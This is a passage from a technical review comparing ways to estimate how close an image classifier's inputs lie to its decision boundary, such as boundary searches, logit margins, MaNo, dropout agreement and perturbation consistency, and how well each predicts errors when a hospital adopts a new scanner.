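Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, observe that natural photographs usually lie very close to a decision boundary, yet keep their predicted class under random noise. This is normal in a space with many dimensions, because almost all of the noise runs parallel to the boundary. For example, if an image with 12,288 values lies 0.2 from a flat boundary and each value receives noise with standard deviation 0.05, the noise has a total length of about 5.5, nearly 28 times the distance to the boundary. But the class changes only if the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary exceeds four standard deviations in the right direction, which happens in about 3 of every 100,000 noisy copies.

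If all boundaries were flat, stability under noise would still rank images in the same order as distance. But real boundaries can enclose small pockets of another class, which a directed search finds and random noise almost always misses. An image next to such a pocket can be as close to the boundary as an image next to a broad region of another class, but much more stable under noise.

Yu and colleagues used both properties to detect tampered (adversarial) images on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They measured closeness by the number of search steps needed to reach another class. Natural photographs needed few steps and were stable under noise. Standard adversarial images also needed few steps but were unstable, so the noise test exposed them. Yu and colleagues then created adversarial images that were stable under noise. These lay deeper inside the wrong class and needed more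 steps to leave it, so detecting both kinds of adversarial image required both measurements.

So even if the input distance is small, a new scanner at the hospital may not change the prediction. The scanner may alter every pixel, but those changes are unlikely to point exactly toward the nearest boundary.

### Networks with ordinary training

Most networks are not trained to resist small changes to their inputs, and almost every image is close to one of their decision boundaries. For GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues could change the prediction with an average perturbation of about 0.2% of the image's Euclidean norm. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Croce and Hein tested, FAB's average L∞ distance for correctly classified images was 0.006, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Image files usually store each value as one of 256 levels, so this is about one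 and a half levels.

Ngnawé and colleagues warn that input distances may mean little for such networks. They want to identify the images that an attacker could alter successfully, and if the attacker can change every pixel value by 8/255, every image may qualify. The hospital, however, only needs to know which images are closer to the boundary than others, and distances on an ordinary network still vary. On CIFAR-10, Brau and colleagues found 849 images within 0.125 of the boundary and 1,636 between 0.375 and 0.5.

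But these differences are hard to measure and may have little to do with accuracy. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's average distance was a third larger than FAB's, so a quick search like DeepFool could easily put an image in the wrong bucket. And if the nearest boundary belongs to a small pocket, the distance to it may not reflect how much the image resembles another class. Experiments are needed to find out whether that distance predicts errors.

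Adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately altered images, moves the boundary further away. In Croce and Hein's experiments, it raised the average L∞ distance on CIFAR-10 from 0.006 to 0.024, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 89.2% to 79.4%. Ngnawé and colleagues used FAB to measure distances for 10,000 test images on many adversarially trained networks. To check the measurements, they compared the share of images that were correctly classified and had distances above 8/255 with the accuracy in a standard attack test with the same limit. On CIFAR-10, the two differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points. On most of these networks, images with larger input distances also had larger logit margins, which take a single pass through the network to compute.

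## Estimating distance from the network's outputs

The searches described above run the network many times on each image. The hospital's system has to compute every image's logits anyway, and these give an exact distance to the boundary in logit space, though not in input space.

### Distance in the last layer

Most classifiers have two parts. A feature extractor turns the image into a list of numbers z, its features. The last layer then computes the logit of each class k as a weighted sum of the features, w_k·z + b_k. The feature extractor does all the bending, so in the space of features the boundary between classes i and j is flat. Ngnawé and colleagues give the distance from z to it as

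(logit of i − logit of j) / ‖w_i − w_j‖.

This is the linear classifier formula again, with features in place of measurements. The feature-space distance is the smallest value this formula gives over all rival classes.

The logit margin is not divided by the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors, so the rival with the smallest margin may not have the nearest boundary. Suppose the predicted class's logit exceeds one rival's by 2 and another's by 3, and the differences between its weight vector and theirs have lengths 4 and 10, respectively. The boundaries are then 2/4 = 0.5 and 3/10 = 0.3 away. The second rival's boundary is closer, although the logit margin of 2 comes from the first.

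If all pairs of weight vectors are equally far apart, the division shrinks every gap by the same factor, so the logit margin ranks images exactly as the feature-space distance does. This always holds with two classes, such as "normal" and "abnormal", because there is only one pair. With more classes it holds approximately. On 26 adversarially trained networks, Ngnawé and colleagues found that replacing the logit margin with the exact feature-space distance changed the rank correlation with input distance by at most 0.04.

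Feature-space distance has no natural unit. If every feature were ten times larger and the weights applied to the features were ten times smaller, the network would compute the same logits, but all the distances would be ten times larger. Distances can therefore be used to rank images only within one network. The nearest point on the boundary may also be one that no image produces. For instance, many networks' features are never negative, but the nearest boundary point may have negative entries.

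### Margins and probabilities

The logit margin depends on two logits, while the top softmax probability depends on all of them. The entropy −Σ p_j·ln p_j and the Gini score 1 − Σ p_j², two other common scores, also depend on all the logits, and both rise as the probability spreads over more classes.

| Logits | Logit margin | Top probability | Entropy | Gini score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3, 1) | 2 | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
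| (5, 3, 3) | 2 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| (5, 2.9, 2.9) | 2.1 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.34 |

The first two images have the same margin, but the second has two strong competing classes instead of one, which lowers its top probability. The third has a larger margin than the first but a lower top probability, so the two scores rank those two images in opposite orders.

The disagreement can be much larger with many classes. If the margin is 2 and there are K classes, the top probability is lowest when all the other classes tie, where it equals 1/(1 + (K − 1)·exp(−2)). This is 0.45 for ten classes and 0.04 for the 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet, while the highest possible value is about 0.88 in both cases. Images in the same margin bucket can therefore have very different top probabilities. With two classes, all four scores put the images in the same order, so the hospital would get the same buckets from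 any of them if it matched the bucket edges.

The margin between the top two classes tracks distance to the decision boundary more closely than the top softmax probability does, because distance depends only on the nearest boundary. But the margin ignores a strong third class, which could also be the correct one. If the softmax probabilities were calibrated, the top one would equal the chance that the prediction is correct, and using the margin instead would only lose information.

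### Margin consistency

Ngnawé and colleagues call a network margin-consistent if its logit margins and input distances put all images in the same order. For any two images x and x′,

input distance of x ≤ input distance of x′ if and only if logit margin of x ≤ logit margin of x′.

They prove that this condition holds exactly when, for every input distance, some cut-off on the logit margin separates the images closer to the boundary than that distance from those further away.

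To test how closely real networks meet this condition, they compared images' logit margins with their FAB distances on 32 adversarially trained networks. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of image pairs that the two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The correlation was at least 0.68 for 30 of the networks. The highest value was about 0.86, meaning that the measures ordered roughly 93% of pairs the same way. On these 30 networks, the logit margin also separated images within 8/255 of the boundary from the rest with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98.

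The other two networks had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.43, although their training was designed to increase input distances. One of them was the most accurate CIFAR-10 network in the study, at 93.7%, so margins can track distances poorly even in an accurate network. For these two, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small extra network to predict distance from the features, using 5,000 training images whose distances they had measured. The correlations rose to 0.57 and 0.62.

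A smooth network need not be margin-consistent, because a Lipschitz constant L sets only an upper limit, L·d, on the margin of an image at distance d. With L = 10, images at distances 1 and 2 can have margins of up to 10 and 20, so the closer image could have a margin of 8 and the farther one a margin of only 3.

Ngnawé and colleagues suggest the stronger condition that, near each image, the feature extractor preserves distances up to a constant factor, at least in the directions that lead to the boundary. As evidence, they found that an image's input distance correlates with how far its features move when the search takes the image across the boundary, and that this movement correlates with the logit margin. They also warn that very long training may destroy the relation, because it can draw the features of all images in a class towards a single point. If the features met there, every image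 in the class would have the same margin.

Their tests used only images from the distribution the networks were trained on. The hospital could check its own network by running a slow search to measure the distance to the boundary for a few hundred images, then comparing their ranking by distance with their ranking by margin. It would have to repeat the check on images from the new scanner.

### Fragile predictions and wrong predictions

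A small margin on a margin-consistent network means that a small change to the input can alter the prediction. The prediction may still be correct, because a fragile image can lie on either side of the boundary, as Ngnawé and colleagues point out. The network can also be wrong when the margin and input distance are both large, for example when a mammogram with a tumour lies deep inside the "normal" region.

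Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, prove that a change to an image can alter the predicted class only if it moves the logits by at least the logit margin divided by √2. For a margin of 2, the logits must move by at least 1.41.

This leads to a guarantee that needs no labels. The method applies mild changes, such as small rotations, blur and noise, to a set of unlabelled images and records the largest movement of the logits for each image. For a 5% guarantee, the margin cut-off is √2 times roughly the 95th percentile of these movements. For a new image from the same distribution, there is at most a 5% chance that its margin exceeds the cut-off and one of the changes still alters its predicted class. The bound held in all 84 runs, but the cut-off may be too low under distribution shift.

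The guarantee concerns only stability. Among unaltered images with similar margins, the distance the logits moved separated correct from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than chance. Once the margin was known, further evidence of fragility added almost nothing to the ability to predict errors.

### MaNo, a score for a whole data set

Xie and colleagues' method, MaNo, combines the logits of all the target images into one number. They interpret the size of each logit as the distance from the features to the surface where that class's logit is zero. That surface differs from the decision boundary as defined here, where two classes tie. Adding 10 to every logit changes these distances but leaves the prediction and the margin the same.

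MaNo first converts each image's logits into non-negative numbers q_1, …, q_K that add up to one. It then raises all of these numbers to the fourth power, averages them over the N images and K classes, and takes the fourth root:

score = (Σ q_ik⁴ / (N·K))^(1/4).

The fourth power gives most of the weight to confident predictions. With softmax, a data set whose images all have logits (5, 3, 1) scores 0.66, and one whose images all have logits (5, 3, 3) scores 0.60. Xie and colleagues prove that a higher score means a lower average of a certain kind of entropy. With a power of two instead of four, that entropy would be half the Gini score.

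With ten classes, the score lies between 0.10 and 0.56, so it can't be read as a percentage. Even a perfectly accurate and completely certain network scores 0.56. To turn scores into accuracies, Xie and colleagues fitted a line using data sets on which they knew the network's accuracy.

Xie and colleagues mainly argue that softmax amplifies errors in the logits when it converts them to probabilities. Softmax takes the exponential of each logit, so an error of 2 in one logit multiplies that class's weight by exp(2), or about 7.4. If the true logits are (3, 2, 1) and the network computes (5, 2, 1), the top softmax probability rises from 0.67 to 0.94. They propose replacing the exponential with the first terms of its series, 1 + z + z²/2, and then subtracting the smallest value so that none is negative. With this formula, the same error raises the top value from 0.71 to 0.86.

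The polynomial takes the same value, 8.5, at z = 3 and z = −5, so it can give a class that the network firmly rejects as much weight as the predicted class.

MaNo uses the polynomial when the network's softmax outputs on the target data are close to uniform on average, and softmax otherwise. This rule is meant to avoid softmax where the network is poorly calibrated, but it measures only how confident the network is. If a new scanner made the network confidently wrong, MaNo would use softmax despite the poor calibration.

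Xie and colleagues used R², where 1 is a perfect fit, to measure how well a straight line fitted to each score predicts accuracy across many shifted test sets. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, MaNo's average R² was 0.996, compared with 0.916 for average top softmax probability. The gap was much wider, 0.891 to 0.437, on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, where the networks had to classify images in styles missing from their training data. For one network on PACS, adding the new conversion raised MaNo's R² from 0.541 to 0.827. On another collection, Office-Home, R² barely changed, from 0.929 without the conversion to 0.926 with it.

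### Successors to MaNo

Deng, who had also worked on MaNo, and colleagues later compared 12 scores on other networks and data sets. MaNo's average R² was 0.882, only slightly above the 0.863 of average top probability, and its R² fell to 0.391 for one modern network, ConvNeXt, on corrupted ImageNet images. The nuclear norm, which Deng had also helped to develop, did best, with an average R² of 0.984. It is the sum of the singular values of the table of softmax outputs, and it is high when the network is confident and spreads its predictions over many classes. A network that confidently put every image in the same class would get the highest possible MaNo score but a low nuclear norm.

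This is a poor fit for breast screening, where about 97% of examinations are normal and a good classifier should predict "normal" nearly every time. Deng and colleagues found that the nuclear norm became less reliable when the rarest class had fewer than 0.4 times as many examples as the most common one. In screening the ratio is about 0.03.

In *ALSA*, Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2025) use labelled source data to learn which regions of logit space contain correct predictions. They train reference points, called anchors, each of which raises or lowers the estimated chance of a correct prediction for logits that point in a similar direction. Averaging this chance over the target images gives an estimate of accuracy, so the method needs no line fitted to other data sets. They argue that softmax discards useful information about the size of the logits. However, their method compares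 only directions, so it treats (5, 3, 1) and (10, 6, 2) alike, although their margins are 2 and 4.

ALSA had mixed results against a simple method. That method picks a cut-off so that the share of source examples with a higher top probability equals the source accuracy, then uses the share of target examples above the cut-off as its estimate of target accuracy. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, ALSA's average error was 4.2 percentage points and the simple method's was 2.3. On product reviews with a changed mix of subgroups, ALSA's was 1.0 and the simple method's was 5.9.

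Liu and colleagues also plotted the logits of a two-class bird classifier. Errors for one class extended much further from the boundary than errors for the other, so the same margin meant a different accuracy for each class. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports accuracy estimates for heart images from only the two rarest classes. With one calibration for all classes, the estimates were off by 9.8 points using top probability and 8.1 using a Gini-type score. Calibrating each class separately reduced these errors to 4.4 and 4.1 points, a much bigger gain than switching scores.

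All these scores are computed from the outputs of the network under test, so the network's errors can affect them. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* therefore blends the network's predictions with those of CLIP, a general model trained on images and captions, and measures how closely the network agrees with the blend. Its average error across 18 data sets was 6.53 points, only slightly below the 6.72 of the best method that used the network alone. Replacing CLIP with another general model raised the error to 7.32.

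### Language models choosing among fixed options

A language model computes a logit for every token, or piece of text, that could come next. For a question with options A to D, researchers can treat the model as a four-class classifier by comparing only the logits of those four letters. The logit margin then equals the difference between the log-probabilities of the two highest-scoring letters, because the term that normalises the probabilities cancels.

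When the input is text, the smallest change that alters the answer is hard to define, but researchers can test particular changes. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) reordered the options of multiple-choice questions for 41 models on 12 benchmarks. A small gap between a model's top two probabilities predicted that it would change its answer, with a median AUROC of 0.85. This held even among questions that the model got wrong in every order, so, as with images, the gap predicted fragility whether or not the answer was correct.

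The margin predicted correctness less well in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, November 2026), which tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Jais-7B. It separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73 for Qwen in English, but only 0.58 for Jais in Arabic. The option probabilities were also far too high. Qwen gave one option a probability above 0.99 on 69% of the English questions, but answered only 66% of those correctly.

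The boundary depends on what counts as an option. Jais often answered with the Arabic form of a letter, so Mariya added the probabilities of the Arabic and Latin forms. Counting only Latin letters changed the predicted option on 35% of the Arabic questions.

When a model writes out its reasoning before choosing a letter, that text has usually settled the choice by the time the model writes the letter. The margin then measures how firmly the letter follows from the text rather than how close the question is to the boundary. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) sampled 64 answers from Qwen2.5-7B to each of 198 hard science questions. Answers that disagreed with the model's most frequent answer to the same question still had a median margin of at least 20.4, or odds of about 700 million to one. Large margins were somewhat more common among correct answers across the whole benchmark,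 but not among answers to the same question.

Free text has no such boundary because it has no fixed list of classes. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are different strings but the same diagnosis, so the output can change without changing the answer. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Score, Two Decisions* that a margin is meaningful only when one model scores a common set of distinct alternatives. When a model generates free text repeatedly, its two highest-scoring samples are usually the same string, so there is no runner-up to measure a distance from.

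## Estimating distance from repeated predictions

In Aries, Hu and colleagues switch off random units of the network and measure how often repeated runs give the same label, rather than using input distance or logit margin. Other researchers make small changes to the image and leave the network as it is.

### Dropout

Dropout began as a training method that sets a random selection of the network's units to zero at each step, which keeps the network from fitting the training data too closely. After training, people normally turn dropout off and scale the weights to compensate. With all units active, an image gets the same logits every time.

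Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, keep dropout on during prediction, a method called Monte Carlo dropout. Each pass through the network uses a different random selection of units, so the same image can get different logits and even different labels. The method works on any network trained with dropout, and the passes can run in parallel. Gal and Ghahramani prove that training with dropout approximates a form of Bayesian inference, so each pass can be treated as a prediction from a network sampled from those that are plausible given the training data.

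They illustrated this with a handwritten digit 1, rotated in steps to make 12 images. They ran each image through a digit classifier 100 times, switching off each unit before the last layer with probability 0.5. The classifier labelled the first five images "1", the next two "5" and the last five "7". For the upright digit, the logit for "1" stayed well above the others. For the images in the middle, the ranges of the logits overlapped, so the label could depend on which units were off.

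This overlap is why a label that changes between passes suggests a nearby boundary. Switching units off moves the logits, and the label changes only if the movement closes the gap between the top class and another class. Suppose there are two classes and the gap follows a bell curve across passes, with a standard deviation of 2. An image with an average gap of 2 keeps its label in 84% of passes, and one with an average gap of 6 keeps it in 99.9%.

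### The label variation ratio

Hu and colleagues define the label variation ratio (LVR) of an image as

LVR = (number of passes that give the most frequent label) / (total number of passes).

If 31 of 50 passes give "cat", the most common label, the LVR is 31/50 = 0.62. Despite the name, a high LVR means that the passes agree. The usual variation ratio, which Zhang, Du and colleagues (2020) also use in *Towards Characterizing Adversarial Defects of Deep Learning Software*, is one minus this share, or 0.38 here. Hu and colleagues explain that images near the boundary have low LVRs, but later mistakenly describe images with high LVRs as "closer to the decision boundary". This contradicts their definition and, if accuracy rises with distance, their finding that accuracy rises with LVR.

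Another 50 passes on the same image would probably give a different count. The standard error of the LVR is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 50) ≈ 0.07.

Hu and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into 50 buckets, each 0.02 wide, so this error spans more than three buckets. Reducing it to the width of one bucket would take about 590 passes.

The top bucket, where all 50 passes agree, groups together images whose labels are not equally stable. An image that keeps its label in 99% of passes in the long run has a 61% chance of landing there, and one that keeps it in 95% still has an 8% chance. For one CIFAR-10 network, the top bucket held 7,969 of 10,000 images. LVR can't rank these images, although their logit margins still differ.

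If the hospital uses the same number of passes on its old and new images, this noise affects both alike. But the noise puts images with different long-run shares into the same bucket, so the bucket's accuracy can change when the mix of those images changes. The same can happen when a bucket covers a range of distances.

LVR also doesn't measure how the remaining 19 passes are distributed. It is 0.62 whether they all give "dog" or are spread over eight other classes. It also doesn't depend on which label the network gives with dropout off. If that label is "dog", the hospital receives a prediction that at most 19 of the 50 passes support, while the LVR measures the agreement on "cat". Zhang and colleagues also tested a version that counts how many passes disagree with the prediction made with dropout off. Of the five scores they compared, this one and the gap between the top two softmax probabilities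 best separated correctly classified images from adversarial ones.

### Moving the boundary instead of the image

Input distance measures how far an image must move to reach a fixed boundary, whereas dropout moves the boundary and leaves the image unchanged. Zhang and colleagues similarly distinguish a score from one ordinary pass, which reflects distance to a single network's boundary, from dropout, which combines many networks with different weights. LVR is therefore not a geometric distance, and a small example shows how much the two can differ.

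Suppose two classes have a logit difference of z1 − z2 + 0.5, where z1 and z2 are features from an earlier layer. One image has features (3, 1.5) and another has (1.5, 0). Both have a logit margin of 2, and both lie 2/√2 ≈ 1.41 from the boundary in feature space. Dropout then switches each feature off with probability 0.5. The first image changes class whenever z1 is off and z2 is on, which happens in a quarter of the passes. The second never changes class, because its logit difference is always at least 0.5. In the long run, their LVRs are 0.75 and 1.

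Conversely, images at different distances can have the same LVR. If the last layer had no constant term, doubling all of an image's features would double its logit margin and its feature-space distance. But it would also double the effect of switching off each feature, so every pass would give the same label as before.

LVR also depends on the dropout rate, the probability of switching off each unit. With a rate of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the first image in the example changes class in only 9% of passes. The hospital would therefore have to use the same rate on both data sets. It would also need access to the network's inner units, which it would not have if the vendor supplied only labels.

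The difference between LVR and distance could be useful for inputs unlike anything in the training data. Gal and Ghahramani point out that a network can classify such an input with a softmax probability of 1. The input may lie far from that network's boundary, but other networks that fit the training data equally well might classify it differently. An image from a new scanner could therefore have a large logit margin and a low LVR. Whether dropout reveals this disagreement depends on the network. In Gal and Ghahramani's regression experiments, the spread between passes kept growing away from the training data for networks with ReLU units, but levelled off for networks with tanh units, whose output is bounded.

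### Randomly mutated networks

Like dropout, small random changes to a trained network can move the boundary. In *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018) make such changes, for example by inverting the activation of a few units. They keep only the changed networks, called mutants, that have at least 90% of the original network's accuracy. For each image, they then compute the share of mutants whose label differs from the original network's.

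Wang and colleagues wanted to detect adversarial images, but also tested ordinary test images that the network had misclassified. With 500 mutants of a CIFAR-10 network, each with 0.3% of its units changed, labels changed on average 2.2% of the time for correctly classified images and 18% for misclassified ones. When they changed 0.7% of the units, the figures were 7.3% and 40%. The difference was just as clear on handwritten digits. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that adversarial images usually lie just across the decision boundary, so a small random shift in the boundary is likely to put them back on the other side. Ordinary errors would behave the same way if they also lie close to the boundary. The experiment doesn't show whether using mutants provides any information beyond the logit margin.

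Hu and colleagues tried replacing dropout with mutants in Aries. They changed 10% of the network for CIFAR-10 and 1% for Tiny-ImageNet, again discarding mutants that lost too much accuracy. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, of the final accuracy estimate over 13 kinds of altered images.

| Data set | Network | Error with mutants | Error with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet20 | 2.40 | 0.50 |
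| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 1.28 | 0.87 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet101 | 7.19 | 0.27 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | DenseNet121 | 11.41 | 0.79 |

Mutants gave better estimates than dropout in 10 of 26 cases on CIFAR-10, but worse ones in every case on Tiny-ImageNet. Hu and colleagues suggest that dropout reflects the boundary the network learned because similar patterns of missing units occurred during training. A random mutation can change that boundary completely, even if overall accuracy stays about the same.

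This explanation is plausible, but the experiment measured errors in estimated accuracy, not in distance. Aries averages the bucket estimate with a second estimate based on the share of images in the top bucket. With dropout on ResNet101, the two estimates were each off by about seven points in opposite directions, so their average was off by only 0.27 points. The mutants may have approximated distance as well as dropout did but produced two errors that didn't cancel. Settling this would require comparing both kinds of agreement with measured input distances.

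### Small changes to the image

The other approach keeps the network fixed and alters the image in ways that should not change its correct label. *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations* (Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich, 2019) compares a classifier's softmax output for a photograph with its output for the mirror image. It measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same, and treats a large difference as a sign of error.

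On classifiers with standard training, the mirror-image score was barely better than the top softmax probability at finding ordinary errors. The AUROCs were 0.814 against 0.806 on the image collection STL-10 and 0.835 against 0.834 on CIFAR-100. A dropout-based score reached 0.803 and 0.834. On classifiers with adversarial training, the mirror-image score did worse than the top softmax probability. Bahat and colleagues got better results, 0.846 and 0.864, by training a small extra network on the logits of the original image and several altered versions. Unlike the simpler scores, that network needed labelled examples of correct and wrong predictions.

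Bernhardt and colleagues compared nine confidence scores on six medical imaging data sets and found that none of the more advanced scores consistently beat a simple softmax score. Kalita and Singh explain why small changes to the image might add so little.

### When can a label change?

Their argument starts from the inequality mentioned above, which says that a change can alter the predicted class only if

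logit margin ≤ √2 × length of the logit displacement.

The displacement is the list of changes in the logits. For a rival class to tie with or overtake the predicted class, the fall in the predicted class's logit plus the rise in the rival's must be at least the margin. For a given total, the displacement is shortest when each change is half of it. With logits (5, 3, 1), the shortest displacement that produces a tie is (−1, +1, 0), which has length √2.

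A longer displacement does not always change the label. If only the third logit rises, from 1 to 4, the displacement has length 3, but the first class still has the highest logit.

The proof uses only the logits before and after the change, so it also holds when dropout causes the change, provided the comparison is with the network's ordinary label.

Whether a label changes thus depends on the original logits and the displacement, and the hospital already has the original logits from a single pass. Kalita and Singh conclude that repeated predictions can add information only through the displacement. They state that it adds none if, among images with the same original logits, the displacement is statistically independent of whether the prediction is correct. In that case, no score that combines the logits with the stability of the label or of the confidence can have a higher AUROC than the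 best score based on the logits alone.

For example, a network might correctly classify 80 of 100 images that have the same logits. If a slight blur changes the label of 10% of the correctly classified images and 10% of the misclassified ones, eight correct and two wrong predictions change. The network was originally right on 80% of these unstable images, the same as for the whole group, so stability adds no information about accuracy. If the blur instead changes 5% of the correct predictions and 20% of the wrong ones, four correct and four wrong predictions change. The network was then originally right on only half of the unstable images, so stability helps predict whether it is correct.

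The comparison is with the best possible score based on the logits, which may not be the top softmax probability. So even if the condition holds exactly, repeated predictions could still beat the top softmax probability in practice.

### Results on unaltered test sets

Kalita and Singh made six mildly altered versions of each image, using a rotation of 2 degrees, slightly more brightness, slightly more contrast, faint noise, a slight blur and JPEG compression. Label stability is the share of the six versions that keep the original label. The consistency score is the average of label stability and one minus the mean change in the top softmax probability. If an image keeps its label in five of the six versions and the mean probability change is 0.06, its consistency score is (0.83 + 0.94)/2, or about 0.89.

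As with random noise, the direction of a change to the image mattered, and the size of the change poorly predicted its effect on the label. On CIFAR-10, JPEG compression moved the images half as far in straight-line distance as the brightness change did, but it changed 21.7% of the labels, compared with 2.8% for the brightness change.

The main experiment paired each of four convolutional networks with each of four data sets, one of them retinal scans, for 16 configurations. Kalita and Singh kept the networks' ImageNet features and trained only a new last layer for each data set. They tested transformers in the same way, and also tested 14 networks trained from start to finish on CIFAR-10. The table shows each score's AUROC, which measures how well it separated correct from wrong predictions.

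| Networks | Top softmax probability | Logit margin | Consistency score | Label stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, frozen features | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Transformers, frozen features | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Fully trained on CIFAR-10 | 0.920 | 0.921 | 0.904 | 0.781 |

The consistency score performed worse than the top softmax probability in all 16 convolutional configurations, although it needed seven passes per image instead of one. Stronger changes made it worse, and on the fully trained networks its AUROC fell from 0.903 with the mildest changes to 0.755 with the strongest.

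Label stability may have done so badly partly because, with six altered versions, it can take only seven values, which leaves many images tied. The consistency score also uses how much the probabilities change, which breaks many of the ties, but it still ranked second, behind a single pass.

The earlier comparison of images with similar margins is a direct test of this explanation. In each of 84 runs, Kalita and Singh divided the images into ten groups by logit margin. Within these groups, displacement had the average AUROC of 0.515 reported earlier, and it was above 0.5 in only 37 runs. Label stability reached 0.535. Adding both measures to a statistical model that already used the margin raised its AUROC by 0.003. These results are what the redundancy condition would predict, although strictly it requires images to have identical logits, not just similar margins. The images whose labels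 changed mostly had small margins, so the margin had already ranked them as doubtful.

All of this concerns changes to the image, and Kalita and Singh did not test LVR. Dropout changes the logits by disabling units, and the change might depend on whether the prediction is correct even among images with the same margin, for instance if wrong predictions rely on fewer units. The closest evidence comes from Bahat and colleagues, who found that a dropout-based score did no better than the top softmax probability. Kalita and Singh also limit their conclusion to data where the original output is not misleading, because consistency added information under some distribution shifts, such as added noise.

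### Averaging instead of counting

One use of repeated predictions beat the single pass. On the networks fully trained on CIFAR-10, Kalita and Singh averaged the softmax outputs over mirrored and slightly shifted copies of each image. The resulting confidence had an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for the top softmax probability from a single pass. On another set of 13 networks, both measures had an AUROC of 0.865, while the share of copies that agreed on the label had an AUROC of only 0.742.

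Counting how many altered copies of an image keep its original label ignores the probabilities the network assigns to those labels. Suppose a network chooses between two classes and gives its prediction for each of two images a softmax probability of 0.7. Four altered copies of the first image give the predicted class probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, and four copies of the second give 0.6, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6. Every copy keeps the original label, so both images have perfect label agreement, but the average probabilities are 0.825 and 0.625. If the original probabilities depended partly on chance details, such as the object's exact position in the frame, the averages are better estimates of how likely each prediction is to be correct.

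Kalita and Singh regard this gain as consistent with their redundancy condition. But the same proof would also cover averages, so if the condition held exactly for the mirrored and shifted copies, no average over them could beat the best score from the original logits. Therefore, either the top softmax probability was not that best score, or the copies contained information about correctness that the logits lacked.

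The hospital could average its dropout passes in the same way. Gal and Ghahramani average the outputs to get the network's prediction. The 50 passes used to compute an LVR are also enough to compute an average softmax probability. That average would distinguish many of the images in the top bucket, which all have an LVR of 1.

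## How well distance ranks errors and models on unshifted data

Suppose the hospital's new images come from the same kinds of patients and the same scanner as its old ones. If distance from the boundary tracks accuracy at all, it should do so here. Within one network, misclassified images should lie closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones. Images should also lie further from the boundary in more accurate networks. The evidence for the first claim is good, but the evidence for the second depends on how researchers measure the distance.

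### Correct and wrong predictions

Mickisch and colleagues measured distances to the decision boundary during training and found that misclassified images were on average much closer to it than correctly classified ones, under both ordinary and adversarial training. They ran DeepFool on 1,000 randomly chosen images after each of the first 40 passes through the training data, using both the L2 and L∞ norms. Their main network was a convolutional one for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and they repeated the experiment with fully connected networks on Fashion-MNIST and on handwritten digits. They plotted the distances but did not compute an AUROC, so their results don't show how reliably distance would identify individual errors.

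Their explanation is that training penalises errors, which pushes the boundary towards misclassified images. Most images that the network misclassified after one training pass had also been misclassified after the previous pass, so the boundary kept approaching the same images. Once the boundary moves past an image, the network classifies it correctly, but the image is still very close to the boundary, so a short distance can mark an image that the network has only just learned. Test images play no part in training but showed the same difference, presumably because they resemble training images.

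Yan and Weng (2025), in *RAT*, computed an AUROC. They measured L∞ distances to the decision boundary for a ResNet18 after three kinds of training. One kind, reversed training, altered each training image to make it easier to classify, which brings the boundary closer. The table gives median distances in ten-thousandths.

| Training | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
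| Ordinary | 8.91 | 1.67 | 0.829 |
| Adversarial | 33.38 | 4.91 | 0.825 |
| Reversed | 2.49 | 0.45 | 0.825 |

Distance ranked errors about equally well in all three cases, although the distances differed by a factor of more than ten. A typical wrong prediction after adversarial training was further from the boundary than a typical correct one after reversed training. The hospital therefore can't use one network's distance cut-off for another.

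Yan and Weng then combined the two methods, pushing the boundary away from training images the network classified correctly and towards those it misclassified. They report that this reduced one standard measure of undetected errors by up to 29.3% compared with earlier methods.

They also found that crude distance estimates were good enough to detect errors. Their fastest method uses a single gradient to choose a direction, then takes a small step in that direction to measure how quickly the predicted class's lead over each rival class shrinks. If the predicted class leads a rival by 2, and a step of 0.01 reduces the lead by 0.05, the lead shrinks by 5 per unit of distance, so the estimated distance is 2/5 = 0.4. The final estimate is the smallest of these distances across all rivals. This method detected errors about as well as slower searches such as FAB and DeepFool, and made the calculation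 46.5 times faster.

In this formula, input distance is approximately the logit margin divided by the slope, the rate at which the margin shrinks as the image changes. Distance can therefore improve on the margin only if the slope is related to whether the prediction is correct. Yan and Weng report that distance did better than other confidence scores on many of their benchmarks, which suggests that the slope is sometimes related to correctness. Kalita and Singh's earlier result, that logit movement was almost unrelated to correctness at similar margins, suggests otherwise.

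### Images that change class too easily

Another test is whether, among images the network classifies with equal confidence, those that change class more easily are more often wrong. Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, ran this test with a boundary search that, like HopSkipJump, needs only the network's predictions. They measured each unlabelled image's distance as the average change per pixel, then fitted a smooth curve of distance against confidence. An image's adversarial distance is its measured distance minus the curve's value at its confidence. A negative value means that the image changed class more easily than expected for its confidence.

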